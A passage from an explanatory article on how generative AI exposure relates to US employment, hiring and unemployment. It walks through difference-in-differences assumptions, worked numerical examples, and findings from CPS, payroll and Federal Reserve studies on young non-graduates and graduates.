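The two regressions can give different results without either being wrong. If employers cut jobs only in 2026, the three-year comparison includes the whole cut, while the fixed-effects regression averages it with earlier quarters without cuts. For total employment, the fixed-effects estimate is −0.60 log points (1.35). A standard deviation in the fixed-effects regression describes variation across both occupations and quarters, so the sizes of the two estimates are not directly comparable.

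### When the difference is due to AI

β measures the effect of AI only if, without generative AI, occupations whose exposure rose more would have followed the same path as similar occupations whose exposure rose less. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

Dominski and Lee check for earlier trends with a placebo window, comparing late 2021 to late 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier. The employment estimate for all workers is 0.49 log points (1.25), so there is no sign that exposed occupations were already losing jobs. The test is less reassuring for graduates, whose unemployment rate was already falling by 0.28 percentage points (0.11) per standard deviation of exposure. No placebo window can rule out another cause that began around the same time as ChatGPT, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

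The pandemic also limits the choice of starting date. In spring 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the least exposed quartile and 5 in the most exposed. A comparison starting then would pick up the recovery of in-person work and make exposed occupations look worse. Starting in early 2023 reduces this problem, but ChatGPT had already been available for a few months, so the estimates would miss any immediate response to it.

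Because β is relative, it also misses any effect that AI has on all occupations equally, which δ(t) absorbs. β can be negative because employment fell in more exposed occupations or because it grew in less exposed ones. Groups of occupations with below-average exposure growth, including healthcare, account for about two fifths of the estimated fall in workers under 30, partly because employment of young workers grew in some of them.

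### The problem with doses

AI exposure rose in every occupation, so, unlike a drug trial, a comparison of occupations has no untreated group. Even for cafeteria attendants and bartenders' helpers, the group with the smallest increase, exposure rose by 8.6 points. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that comparing groups that received more and less of a treatment requires a stronger assumption than comparing treated groups with untreated ones.

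Suppose AI reduces employment by 1 percent among bus drivers, whose exposure rose by 20 points, and by 10 percent among claims clerks, whose exposure rose by 44 points. The clerks' extra 24 points may explain only part of the 9-percentage-point difference. An increase of 20 points might have reduced the clerks' employment by 4 percent, for example because cheaper claims processing attracts few new customers. The extra 24 points would then account for 6 percentage points of the difference, and the other 3 would arise because the two occupations respond differently to the same increase in exposure.

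In symbols, let T(d, g) be the effect that a dose of d would have on occupations that actually received g. Then

T(44, 44) − T(20, 20) = [T(44, 44) − T(20, 44)] + [T(20, 44) − T(20, 20)]

or, in the example, −9 = −6 − 3. The −6 is the effect of more exposure on the clerks, and Callaway and colleagues call the −3 selection bias. It disappears under "strong" parallel trends, which requires that low-dose occupations show how high-dose occupations would have done at the low dose. Placebo windows cannot test this, because no occupation had received any dose yet.

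Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) explicitly make this assumption in a similar study of 85 occupation groups, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They describe it partly as occupations not selecting into higher exposure because of its expected effects. Occupations hardly choose their exposure, since the scores come from task descriptions. But the clerks in the example did not choose theirs either, and differences in demand or training costs are enough to cause the bias.

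A single slope can also hide the shape of the relationship. Callaway and colleagues show that this kind of regression typically gives more weight to doses near the average and less to extreme ones. If AI affected employment only in the most exposed occupations, β could describe both those occupations and the rest poorly. Multiplying β by 2.6 to compare quartiles assumes that the relationship is linear. Hartley and colleagues also compare the top and bottom quartiles directly, which avoids that assumption but still compares a high dose with a low one.

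A steady decline in jobs as exposure rises would be better evidence than a gap between office work and manual work. Callaway and colleagues quote the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who argued that the case against smoking was much stronger because deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. However, three quarters of the variation in exposure growth is between 22 broad groups, such as office support and construction, so comparisons across all occupations rely heavily on gaps between broad types of work.

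### Layoffs, hiring freezes and shorter hours

The CPS counts unemployed people under their last occupation, so an occupation's unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people who last worked in it, divided by the sum of that number and the number who work in it now.

Suppose 1,000 claims clerks have jobs, with 800 working 40 hours a week and 200 working 20, and another 50 are unemployed. Employers then cut total hours by 10 percent in one of four ways.

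| | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Average hours | Part-time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% | 36.0 | 20% |
| Hiring freeze: 100 clerks leave and nobody replaces them | 900 | 50 | 5.3% | 36.0 | 20% |
| Layoffs: 100 clerks lose their jobs and look for work | 900 | 150 | 14.3% | 36.0 | 20% |
| Everyone works a tenth less | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% | 32.4 | 20% |
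| 180 full-time clerks go down to 20 hours | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% | 32.4 | 38% |

In the hiring freeze, the 100 clerks retire or move to other occupations. Applicants from outside the occupation do not count as unemployed clerks, so the clerks' unemployment rate rises slightly, only because its denominator includes fewer employed clerks. Layoffs cause the same fall in employment, 10.5 log points, but triple the unemployment rate. Cuts in hours change neither employment nor the unemployment rate.

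In practice, the two patterns are harder to tell apart. A hiring freeze also makes it harder for the 50 unemployed clerks to return, so their number would probably grow. And if all 100 dismissed clerks have found other work or stopped looking by the time of the survey, the unemployment rate is 5.3 percent, the same as in the hiring freeze.

Comparing early 2023 with early 2026 misses any spell of unemployment that began and ended in between. Only layoffs that were recent, or that left people unemployed for a long time, would show up. This weakens one of Dominski and Lee's arguments. They think it unlikely that young workers simply moved from exposed occupations to others, because the workers would have had to do so without becoming unemployed.

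Unemployment can rise without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of unemployed people also includes those who quit and immediately start looking for another job, and those who return to job hunting after time away. For example, a former clerk who looks for work after two years raising a child is counted as an unemployed clerk.

Hartley and colleagues measure job loss more directly. They link interviews with the same people in consecutive months and calculate how many of those employed in one month are unemployed in the next. In occupations where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, this monthly rate rose by 0.14 percentage points more (standard error 0.12) after ChatGPT's release, and job postings fell by 2.7 percent (standard error 2.7). Neither result is clearly different from zero, and they conclude that they can rule out anything close to the mass displacement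 people fear. But the confidence interval for the monthly rate extends to a rise of 0.37 points, and the usual rate is about 1.1 percent. The data are therefore compatible with a rise of a third in the number of people becoming unemployed, which would be a serious problem for the occupations concerned. The data also end in November 2025.

Average hours can also change because the mix of part-time and full-time workers changes, so Dominski and Lee check for this by counting the two groups separately. If 100 part-time clerks left and nobody replaced them, average hours would rise, but the number of full-time clerks would stay the same. If part-time clerks were moving to full-time work instead, the number of full-time clerks would rise.

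The researchers also run the fixed-effects regression on individual survey respondents, adjusting for age, sex, race, education and region. If average hours in exposed occupations rise but the hours of workers with the same characteristics do not, the mix of workers has probably changed rather than the length of their working week. But this regression does not follow people over time, so it cannot show whether a particular worker's hours changed.

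### Changes the comparison cannot detect

The CPS does not record which tasks people do, so a clerk whose tasks change but whose hours stay the same looks unaffected. So does a clerk whose employer dismisses them and immediately rehires them as a contractor. Data on employment, unemployment and hours therefore cannot show whether graduates' work has become more project-based or their roles have changed.

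The data also do not show which employers use AI. If AI cut clerical jobs by 20 percent at employers with a quarter of those jobs and had no effect elsewhere, the occupation would lose 5 percent of its jobs. Hartley and colleagues express their estimates in terms of AI use by predicting each occupation's use from its exposure score. This makes the estimates easier to interpret but only changes their units, so it adds no information about what happens when an employer adopts AI.

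Workers who change occupation can make the effect look too large. If 100 of 1,000 claims clerks become bus drivers, joining 1,000 existing drivers, the number of clerks falls by 10.5 log points and the number of drivers rises by 9.5, so the comparison shows a gap of 20 log points although everyone still has a job. Linking people's monthly interviews could reveal these moves, but the occupation codes are noisy. In Dominski and Lee's linked data, about 7 percent of people who are employed in two consecutive months have a different occupation code in the second month. Even among those who report the same employer, 2 percent do. Dominski and Lee therefore consider movements into and out of employment a cleaner measure than movements between occupations.

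## Workers without degrees: layoffs or fewer hires

Over the three years to the first half of 2026, national employment of workers without degrees fell by 5.29 log points more (standard error 1.67) for each standard deviation of growth in AI exposure. This estimate doesn't show whether employers laid workers off or hired fewer people. If an insurance office goes from ten people to nine, employment falls by the same amount whether the manager dismissed a clerk or didn't replace a retiree.

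### Mostly the young

Dominski, Boes and Lee split the non-graduates by age. The estimates are again per standard deviation of exposure growth.

| Non-graduates aged | Number employed (log points) | Unemployment rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −9.80 (2.58) | −0.54 (0.40) |
| 30 to 49 | −3.08 (2.32) | 0.23 (0.25) |
| 50 to 64 | −1.32 (2.32) | −0.02 (0.25) |

Only the fall among workers under 30 is clearly different from zero. In the placebo window, the estimate for this group was −1.34 (2.27), so there is no sign that exposed occupations were already losing young non-graduates before ChatGPT. The fall is also visible without a regression. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of young non-graduates fell by an average of 16.2 log points, or about 15 percent, in the most exposed quartile of occupations and rose by 1.9 log points in the least exposed quartile.

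The unemployment rate of young non-graduates did not rise, although layoffs on that scale should have left many former clerks and call-centre workers looking for work. The estimated change, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.3.

It is less certain that young non-graduates did worse than young graduates, whose estimate is −2.87 (3.46). The gap is about 7 log points, but its standard error would be about 4 if the two estimates were independent. Much of the fall is also recent, as the estimate for all workers under 30 is −3.18 (2.66) for the three years ending in late 2025 and −8.16 (2.70) for the three years ending in early 2026.

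### Entrants and leavers

Dominski, Boes and Lee also linked each person's CPS interviews from one month to the next. Someone out of work in March who works as a receptionist in April counts as an entrant, and a receptionist who becomes a van driver counts as a leaver. The table shows how the monthly flows of young non-graduates changed between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, per 100 who worked in the occupation at the start.

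| Monthly flow | Change per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| All entrants | −1.45 (0.63) |
| From unemployment or outside the labour force | −1.04 (0.42) |
| From another occupation | −0.42 (0.45) |
| All leavers | −0.77 (0.61) |
| To unemployment or out of the labour force | −1.15 (0.39) |
| To unemployment only | 0.23 (0.20) |
| To another occupation | 0.38 (0.48) |

Fewer people entered, and most of the shortfall was among people who had not been working the month before. In the placebo window, the number of entrants hardly changed, at 0.09 (0.51). The number of leavers did not rise, as it would have in a wave of layoffs.

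Part of the fall in leavers comes from how the table measures them. It shows leavers per 100 workers employed in 2023, so an occupation that has since shrunk by a tenth has a tenth fewer people who could leave. A hiring freeze also eventually reduces departures, because new recruits tend to leave more often than established staff.

Entry from outside work fell by 1.04 and exit to outside work fell by 1.15, so the two roughly cancel. If the estimates are taken literally, the remaining decline comes from moves between occupations, with fewer young non-graduates switching in and more switching out. But neither change is clearly different from zero, and errors in the occupation codes affect these moves in particular. The estimated net flow, −0.83 (0.69) a month, would remove about 30 workers in every 100 if it lasted three years, three times the measured fall. The linked interviews are good evidence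 that fewer young non-graduates came in from outside work, but they cannot show how much of the total decline this explains.

The estimate for moves into unemployment doesn't rule out layoffs. It is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.17 per 100 workers a month to a rise of 0.63. The usual rate for workers of all ages is about 1.1 per 100 in Hartley and colleagues' data, so the upper end would be a large increase. The flat unemployment rate makes an increase of that size unlikely.

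### Call centres, offices and nurses

An estimate for hundreds of occupations can hide the few that matter most. Dominski, Boes and Lee therefore calculate how much each occupation contributes to it:

β = Σ(w × e × y) / Σ(w × e²)

Here w is the number of young non-graduates in the occupation at the start. The regression predicts each occupation's exposure growth and employment growth from the makeup of its workforce, and e and y are the differences between the actual and predicted figures.

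Suppose there are only two occupations, of equal size. In customer service, exposure rises one standard deviation more than predicted and employment falls 10 log points below prediction. In nursing, exposure rises one standard deviation less than predicted and employment ends up 10 log points above prediction. Each occupation adds −10 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so β is −20/2 = −10. Half of this estimated decline comes from nursing, even though no nurse lost a job.

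The real estimate works in much the same way. The table shows selected occupation groups.

| Occupation group | Average rise in exposure (points) | Share of young non-graduates' jobs | Share of the −9.80 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 38.0 | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 27.2 | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| Protective service | 26.0 | 2.0% | 7.1% |
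| Transportation and material moving | 22.0 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Computer and mathematical | 52.6 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Sales | 37.6 | 12.3% | 0.2% |

About half of the −9.80 estimate comes from groups whose exposure grew less than average. Registered nurses, who can qualify with a two-year degree and so count as non-graduates, contribute as much as customer service representatives, even though the number of young nurses without a bachelor's degree rose. Demand for nurses could easily have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs disappeared from exposed occupations.

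Many jobs did disappear, though. In early 2023, about 770,000 young non-graduates worked as customer service representatives. Over the next three years, that number fell by 25 log points, or roughly 170,000 people, which was 35 percent of the net loss of young non-graduates in the most exposed quartile. The number of young non-graduates also fell by 20 log points both among secretaries and administrative assistants and among bookkeeping clerks.

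Computer occupations had the largest rise in exposure but contribute little, mainly because few young non-graduates work in them. Sales also contributes almost nothing, which is harder to explain because exposure rose as much there as in office work and sales employs almost as many young non-graduates. A rise in exposure evidently does not lead to fewer young workers in every occupation. Excluding office work shrinks the estimate for all workers under 30 from −8.20 to −6.23, which is still clearly below zero, so office work accounts for only part of the result.

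According to Dominski, Boes and Lee, Chandar's *Tracking Employment Changes in AI-Exposed Jobs* (2025), an earlier study of CPS data, found a similar divide. Within the most exposed quartile of occupations, employment up to early 2025 grew in those with many graduates, such as software development, and declined in those with few, such as customer service.

Chandar's contrast is between occupations, so it doesn't show that a degree protects people from AI. In customer service, the number of workers under 30 fell by 26 log points with graduates included and by 25 without them. The number of young graduates in the occupation, about 176,000 at the start, must therefore have fallen about as fast as the number of young non-graduates. These figures come from small samples, but they suggest that young non-graduates are doing badly because of the jobs they tend to hold rather than because they lack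 a degree.

### Payroll records

Payroll data can show more directly whether people are losing jobs or not being hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by the GPT-4 exposure ratings.

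Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

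Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, across age groups and exposure levels. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so separations do not explain the young workers' gap. Their hiring rates, however, diverged between these occupations after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether more young workers were switching to less exposed occupations or ageing out of the 22-to-25 group, and found no meaningful change in either.

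The study groups occupations, rather than individual workers, by the share of workers with a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have one, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. This gap extends to workers up to age 30, so a few years of experience may protect people less in these jobs. In occupations where more than 70 percent have a degree, employment of young workers declined overall and differed only slightly by exposure.

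Splitting occupations by their share of graduates also helps test whether a general hiring slowdown explains the gap. Many jobs exposed to AI require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later, and a slowdown would hit 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs especially hard. In occupations with few graduates, people start at more similar ages whether or not the work is exposed, and the gap still appears.

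The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates halves this gap to 9 points, with a standard error of 5. The ADP sample also has too many large firms and too few shops, hotels and restaurants, where many young non-graduates work. Between 2022 and 2024, growth in the most exposed quintile was 13 points lower in the ADP data but only 2 points lower in the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most on education, health and public administration.

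### The same pattern in earlier downturns

Young workers depend on new hiring more than older workers do, so they may fall behind whenever employers recruit less. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, test how unusual the recent pattern is. They use the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government statistics on employment, hires and separations by industry and state.

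They first calculate how much more employment fell in the most exposed fifth of industries than in other industries for workers aged 22 to 24. They then subtract the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. In the 21 states with data for every period, the results are:

| Period | Young workers' relative change in exposed industries (log points) |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −16.8 (4.7) |
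| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −19.3 (3.7) |
| Recent period, to late 2025 | −17.8 (4.6) |

Generative AI did not cause the first two downturns. One difference in the recent period is that employment in exposed industries fell by 14.3 log points (5.0) for young workers but changed by +2.3 (1.7) for older ones, whereas in the earlier downturns it fell for both age groups. An ordinary recession would be expected to hurt both. The comparison is by age rather than education, and by industry rather than occupation, so it tests the payroll findings more directly than the findings on non-graduates.

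Meng and Chen also show why studies using the same data can differ on hiring and separations. Suppose a call centre hires ten people in January and four of them leave by March. Counting every start gives ten hires and four separations. Counting only people on the payroll at the end of the quarter gives six hires and no separations. Employment rises by six either way, but the first method shows much more turnover. In the recent data, the choice of method changes how much of the decline in young workers' employment is attributed to hiring and how much to separations.

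A decline through hiring does not mean that employers have become less willing to hire young applicants in particular. Suppose that employers normally hire 30 young workers a quarter for every 100 they employ, and 10 older workers for every 100. If they cut all hiring by a tenth, they hire three fewer young workers per 100 employed, but only one fewer older worker. This fits Meng and Chen's findings that lower hiring contributed to the young workers' relative decline, but that their hiring rate did not fall by a larger proportion than the comparison groups' rates.

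Meng and Chen cite findings from Palladino and colleagues on permanent contracts in France that resemble those from the linked CPS interviews. In highly exposed jobs, French employers hired fewer young workers and also ended fewer young workers' contracts.

### Vacancies and pay

Employers who are hiring less might also advertise fewer jobs. Hartley and colleagues found no clear fall in job postings, although their estimate is compatible with a drop of as much as 8 percent for ten percentage points more predicted AI use. They also found no clear rise in moves from work to non-employment, which includes people who stop looking for work.

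Postings can hold steady while the number of young non-graduates falls, because employers can advertise the same number of jobs and fill them with different people. In Dominski, Boes and Lee's data, the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by 4.49 log points (2.13) per standard deviation in the same occupations. If an office of ten replaces a departing 24-year-old without a degree with a 35-year-old graduate, it still posts one vacancy and employs ten people, but young non-graduates hold one job fewer. Postings data can't show how often employers make such replacements.

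Dominski, Boes and Lee's estimate for the hourly earnings of young non-graduates, −0.33 log points (1.97), is too imprecise to show whether young people are avoiding clerical work or employers want fewer of them. Employers would probably have to offer higher pay in the first case, and pay might fall in the second.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduce composition effects in average pay by looking separately at new hires and at workers who stayed with the same employer. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. Base pay for stayers grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not limited to young workers, and the differences were small compared with the gap in employment. Employers often avoid changing wages in the short run, so steady pay doesn't show that demand for these workers held up. The data also exclude bonuses, commissions and overtime.

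### Women and men without degrees

Clerical work employs far more women than men, so the losses may not fall evenly among non-graduates. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, compares average employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations for AI exposure on a scale from 0 to 3.5. One point is roughly the difference between a construction labourer (0.70) and a bank teller (1.64), according to a local news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

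Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, gives the results by education:

| Education | Men, change in employment per point of exposure | Women, change in employment per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither estimate for graduates is statistically significant. The gains for men apply to relatively few people, since men without degrees more often drive trucks, build houses or move freight. Women without degrees more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives.

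AI exposure alone does not easily explain these results. Pew compared men's and women's employment growth within the same occupations, so male and female receptionists have the same exposure score. If AI were simply removing exposed jobs from people without degrees, men's employment in those jobs should have weakened too. Men and women may do different tasks under the same job title, or more men may have entered these occupations, but it is impossible to tell from Pew's figures which explanation is right.

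The long comparison period is another weakness. Pew leaves out 2020 to 2022, but the difference between its two periods still includes whatever changed during the pandemic. Some clerical jobs were also disappearing well before generative AI. The number of accounting clerks fell by nearly a third between 1980 and 2018, according to Autor and Thompson. Dominski, Boes and Lee's comparison starts in 2023 and has a placebo window, so it is better evidence of a recent change, although it does not separate women from men.

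### Is it job loss?

"Reduced entry" describes the data better than "job loss". There are fewer jobs for young non-graduates in call centres and offices, and "job loss" is accurate in that sense, but most people would take it to mean that workers are being dismissed. There is little evidence of that, though the linked interviews are too imprecise to rule out some additional layoffs.

Reduced hiring affects people differently from layoffs. Unlike a laid-off call-centre worker, a 20-year-old who would have got the same job a few years ago often cannot claim unemployment insurance and may never learn that the job would have existed.

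It isn't known what people who miss out on office jobs do instead. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only 1.9 percent lower, so many of them may have found other work. But the payroll study does not follow people who were never hired, so it cannot show whether they took jobs that paid less, stayed in education or gave up looking.

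## Graduates: unemployment, first jobs and employment gains

Young people without degrees became scarcer in exposed occupations, but their unemployment rate did not rise. For graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations, employment and unemployment both went up. Dominski, Boes and Lee estimate these changes between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, per standard deviation of growth in AI exposure:

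| Graduates aged | Number employed (log points) | Unemployment rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −2.87 (3.46) | 0.54 (0.52) |
| 30 to 49 | 4.49 (2.13) | 0.52 (0.21) |
| 50 to 64 | 3.05 (2.99) | 0.52 (0.33) |

The unemployment rate rose by about half a percentage point in every age group, but the estimate is clearly different from zero only for the middle group. For graduates under 30, the employment estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a loss of almost 10 log points to a gain of 4. A loss at the low end of that range would be as large as the one among young non-graduates.

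Changes in young graduates' employment also differed by occupation. The number of workers under 30 fell by 23 log points among management analysts and by 26 among mechanical engineers, two jobs that usually require a degree. Among secretaries and administrative assistants, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 34,000, but the number without degrees fell by about 40,000, so the number with degrees must have grown by several thousand. Samples for single occupations are small, so this is only weak evidence that offices now give more of their clerical jobs to graduates.

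### How employment and unemployment can both rise

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 employed graduates and 33 unemployed graduates who last worked in it, an unemployment rate of 3.2 percent. Three years later it has 1,046 employed and 40 unemployed. Employment has grown by 4.5 log points, and the unemployment rate has risen to 3.7 percent. Both can rise because the total number of graduates in the two groups has grown from 1,033 to 1,086. The newcomers may have come from other occupations or from outside the labour force.

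Some of the employment gains among graduates may come from people who did not change jobs. A graduate who was 28 in 2023 is 31 in 2026, and so has moved from the youngest age group to the middle one, even in the same job. Similarly, someone who finishes a degree while working moves from the non-graduate group to the graduate group. Workers age in every occupation, so ageing would affect the comparison only if exposed occupations had unusually many graduates in their late twenties in 2023. That is plausible after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, but Dominski, Boes and Lee's estimates do not separate ageing from hiring.

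The employment gain is less certain than the loss among young non-graduates. It is just over two standard errors from zero, and Dominski, Boes and Lee tested six combinations of age and education. If exposure had no effect in any of the six, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one estimate that far from zero would still be about one in five. The fixed-effects regression, which uses every quarter since early 2023, shows no gain for graduates of all ages, with an estimate of −0.79 log points (2.06).

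An older trend may also explain part of graduates' employment gains. The placebo estimate for graduates aged 30 to 49 is not significant, but those for all graduates are nearly as large as the recent estimates. The share of full-time workers with a degree rose by 1.76 percentage points (0.35) per standard deviation of exposure in the recent period and by 0.53 points (0.30) in the placebo window. Exposed occupations were probably already hiring more graduates before ChatGPT, though the increase was slower.

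The rise in unemployment has better support. It also appears in the fixed-effects regression, at 0.42 percentage points (0.23) for graduates of all ages. The rise came late, with an estimate of −0.06 (0.32) before 2025 and an increase of 0.31 (0.15) from the start of 2025, when Dominski, Boes and Lee date the workplace use of reasoning models. However, graduate unemployment in these occupations fell by 0.28 points in the placebo window before ChatGPT, so as much as half of the later rise could be a return to normal.

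### More job losses or longer searches

Dominski, Boes and Lee think the combination points to churn, meaning employers hired more graduates while more graduates lost their jobs. The insurance office might hire two graduate data analysts and dismiss a graduate underwriter, adding one person to employment and one to unemployment.

But unemployment can also rise when nobody extra loses a job. Let E be the number of employed people and U the number of unemployed people. Each month a share s of the employed become unemployed (the separation rate), and a share f of the unemployed find work (the job-finding rate). Unemployment is stable when the two flows are equal:

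sE = fU

The unemployment rate is u = U/(E + U). Dividing both sides by E + U gives s(1 − u) = fu, and therefore

u = s/(s + f)

If the separation rate (s) is 1 percent and the job-finding rate (f) is 30 percent, the steady-state unemployment rate, s/(s + f), is 1/31, or 3.2 percent. If f falls to 25 percent, unemployment rises to 1/26, or 3.8 percent, with no increase in layoffs. If f stayed at 30 percent, s would have to rise by a fifth, to 1.2 percent, to produce the same increase.

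| | Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Unemployment rate | Average search | Share of the unemployed out of work for six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0% | 30% | 3.2% | 3.3 months | 12% |
| Slower job finding | 1.0% | 25% | 3.8% | 4.0 months | 18% |
| More separations | 1.2% | 30% | 3.8% | 3.3 months | 12% |

The average search lasts 1/f months, and the last column is (1 − f)⁶, the chance of not finding work six months in a row. The formula leaves out people who enter or leave the labour force and assumes that everyone has the same chance of finding a job. It also describes unemployment only after the flows have settled, but this matters little over three years because, at these rates, about five sixths of the adjustment happens within six months.

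The increase in graduate unemployment is about the same size as the one in the table, so both explanations are arithmetically possible. Distinguishing between them requires data on flows or on how long people search.

Dominski, Boes and Lee's linked CPS interviews allow a rough test of the job-loss half of the churn reading. For all workers aged 30 to 49, with or without a degree, the unemployment rate rose by 0.31 percentage points (standard error 0.15) per standard deviation of exposure. If separations alone caused this rise, about 0.10 more people per 100 workers would have to become unemployed each month. The estimated change is −0.08 (0.07), and even two standard errors above that is 0.06, which is below 0.10. This counts against the job-loss half but is not decisive, because the linked data are noisy and do not show graduates aged 30 to 49 separately. Fewer job losses among non-graduates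 could hide more among graduates.

Among graduates under 30, the number who entered exposed occupations from outside work rose by 0.72 per 100 workers a month (standard error 0.36), whereas among young non-graduates it fell by 1.04. The number of young graduates who became unemployed hardly changed (−0.01, standard error 0.30). More young graduates may also have left for other occupations (1.02, standard error 0.70), although the estimate was almost as high in the placebo window. So there is some evidence of extra hiring but none of extra job loss. The estimate for job loss is too imprecise to rule it out, since an increase of just under 0.2 per 100 workers a month in the number becoming unemployed would be enough to explain the estimated rise in young graduates' unemployment.

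Unemployed graduates can find work more slowly even while the number of graduates in their old occupation grows, because employers may fill posts with people who already have jobs elsewhere or who are returning from outside the labour force. The job-finding rate also depends on openings in every occupation the unemployed person might try, not just their old one.

### Evidence from the Federal Reserve banks

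*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November 2026, examines movements in and out of unemployment since late 2022. Unemployment rose more in occupations with higher AI exposure, especially among young workers. Job separations in these occupations did not speed up, but people who lost or left their jobs took longer to find new ones.

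Kaymak reports headline results separately for young workers but not for graduates, so they do not directly test the churn reading. They still make it less likely, because they show no rise in separations in exposed occupations as a whole. Graduates are 63 percent of workers in the most exposed quartile in Dominski, Boes and Lee's data, so a sharp rise in their separations would probably have raised the overall figure.

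Dominski, Boes and Lee estimate that unemployment among all workers under 30 changed by −0.04 percentage points (0.30). This seems to conflict with Kaymak's result for young workers, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the estimate is compatible with a rise of more than half a point. Their comparison also begins a few months after ChatGPT's release, while Kaymak's goes back to late 2022.

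Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) reached similar conclusions about job finding in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*. They attribute almost all of the recent rise in US unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. The job-finding rate fell most for people with stable employment histories, and more in highly exposed occupations. Many experienced graduates probably belong to both groups, but the categories depend on work history rather than education.

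AI exposure can explain only part of this slowdown. In the companion article *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate that workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. The rate fell most for workers with stable histories in highly exposed occupations, but they are too few to drive the national figure.

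If graduates are searching for longer, more of them should be out of work for six months or more. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that people with at least four years of college are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but less so than before. This is some evidence of longer searches, but it covers graduates from all occupations, so it doesn't link those searches to AI.

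Slower job finding therefore explains the rise in graduate unemployment better than a surge in job losses does. Job churn is still possible, particularly among graduates aged 30 to 49.

### The first job after college

All of these figures classify unemployed people by their last job, which makes new graduates hard to identify. Researchers studying how AI affects first jobs therefore have to define this group another way.

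The job market for new graduates is weak. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the Stanford policy institute SIEPR. Some of their difficulties began long before generative AI. Kaymak said in a talk reported by Business Journal Daily that before 2000, graduates aged 22 to 27 spent less time unemployed than young people with only a high-school education, but that this advantage has been shrinking since.

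Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used CPS data on people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. The season matters because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August, when new graduates enter the market, than in the rest of the year. They also expected 2026 to be the first year in which enough employers used AI to have a visible effect on graduates.

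The researchers found no spike in unemployment among young graduates compared with the previous four summers. As usual, it rose in June and began to decline in July and August. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not recently searched for one, who might include graduates moving home after college. Fairlie and Wu call this group the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still does not rise significantly in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

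A Census Bureau working paper from September 2026 gives a much worse picture. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measure exposure by what people studied. They first find out which occupations each major's graduates entered before generative AI, then average the exposure of those occupations:

exposure of a major = Σ (share of its graduates in an occupation × that occupation's exposure)

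Suppose half of a major's graduates become accountants, with an exposure score of 50, 30 percent become office clerks, with a score of 40, and 20 percent become shop managers, with a score of 30. The major's score is 25 + 12 + 6 = 43. A graduate keeps this score whether they find an accounting job, work in a café or have no job. The occupational shares date from before generative AI, so the score does not change if graduates later avoid exposed jobs.

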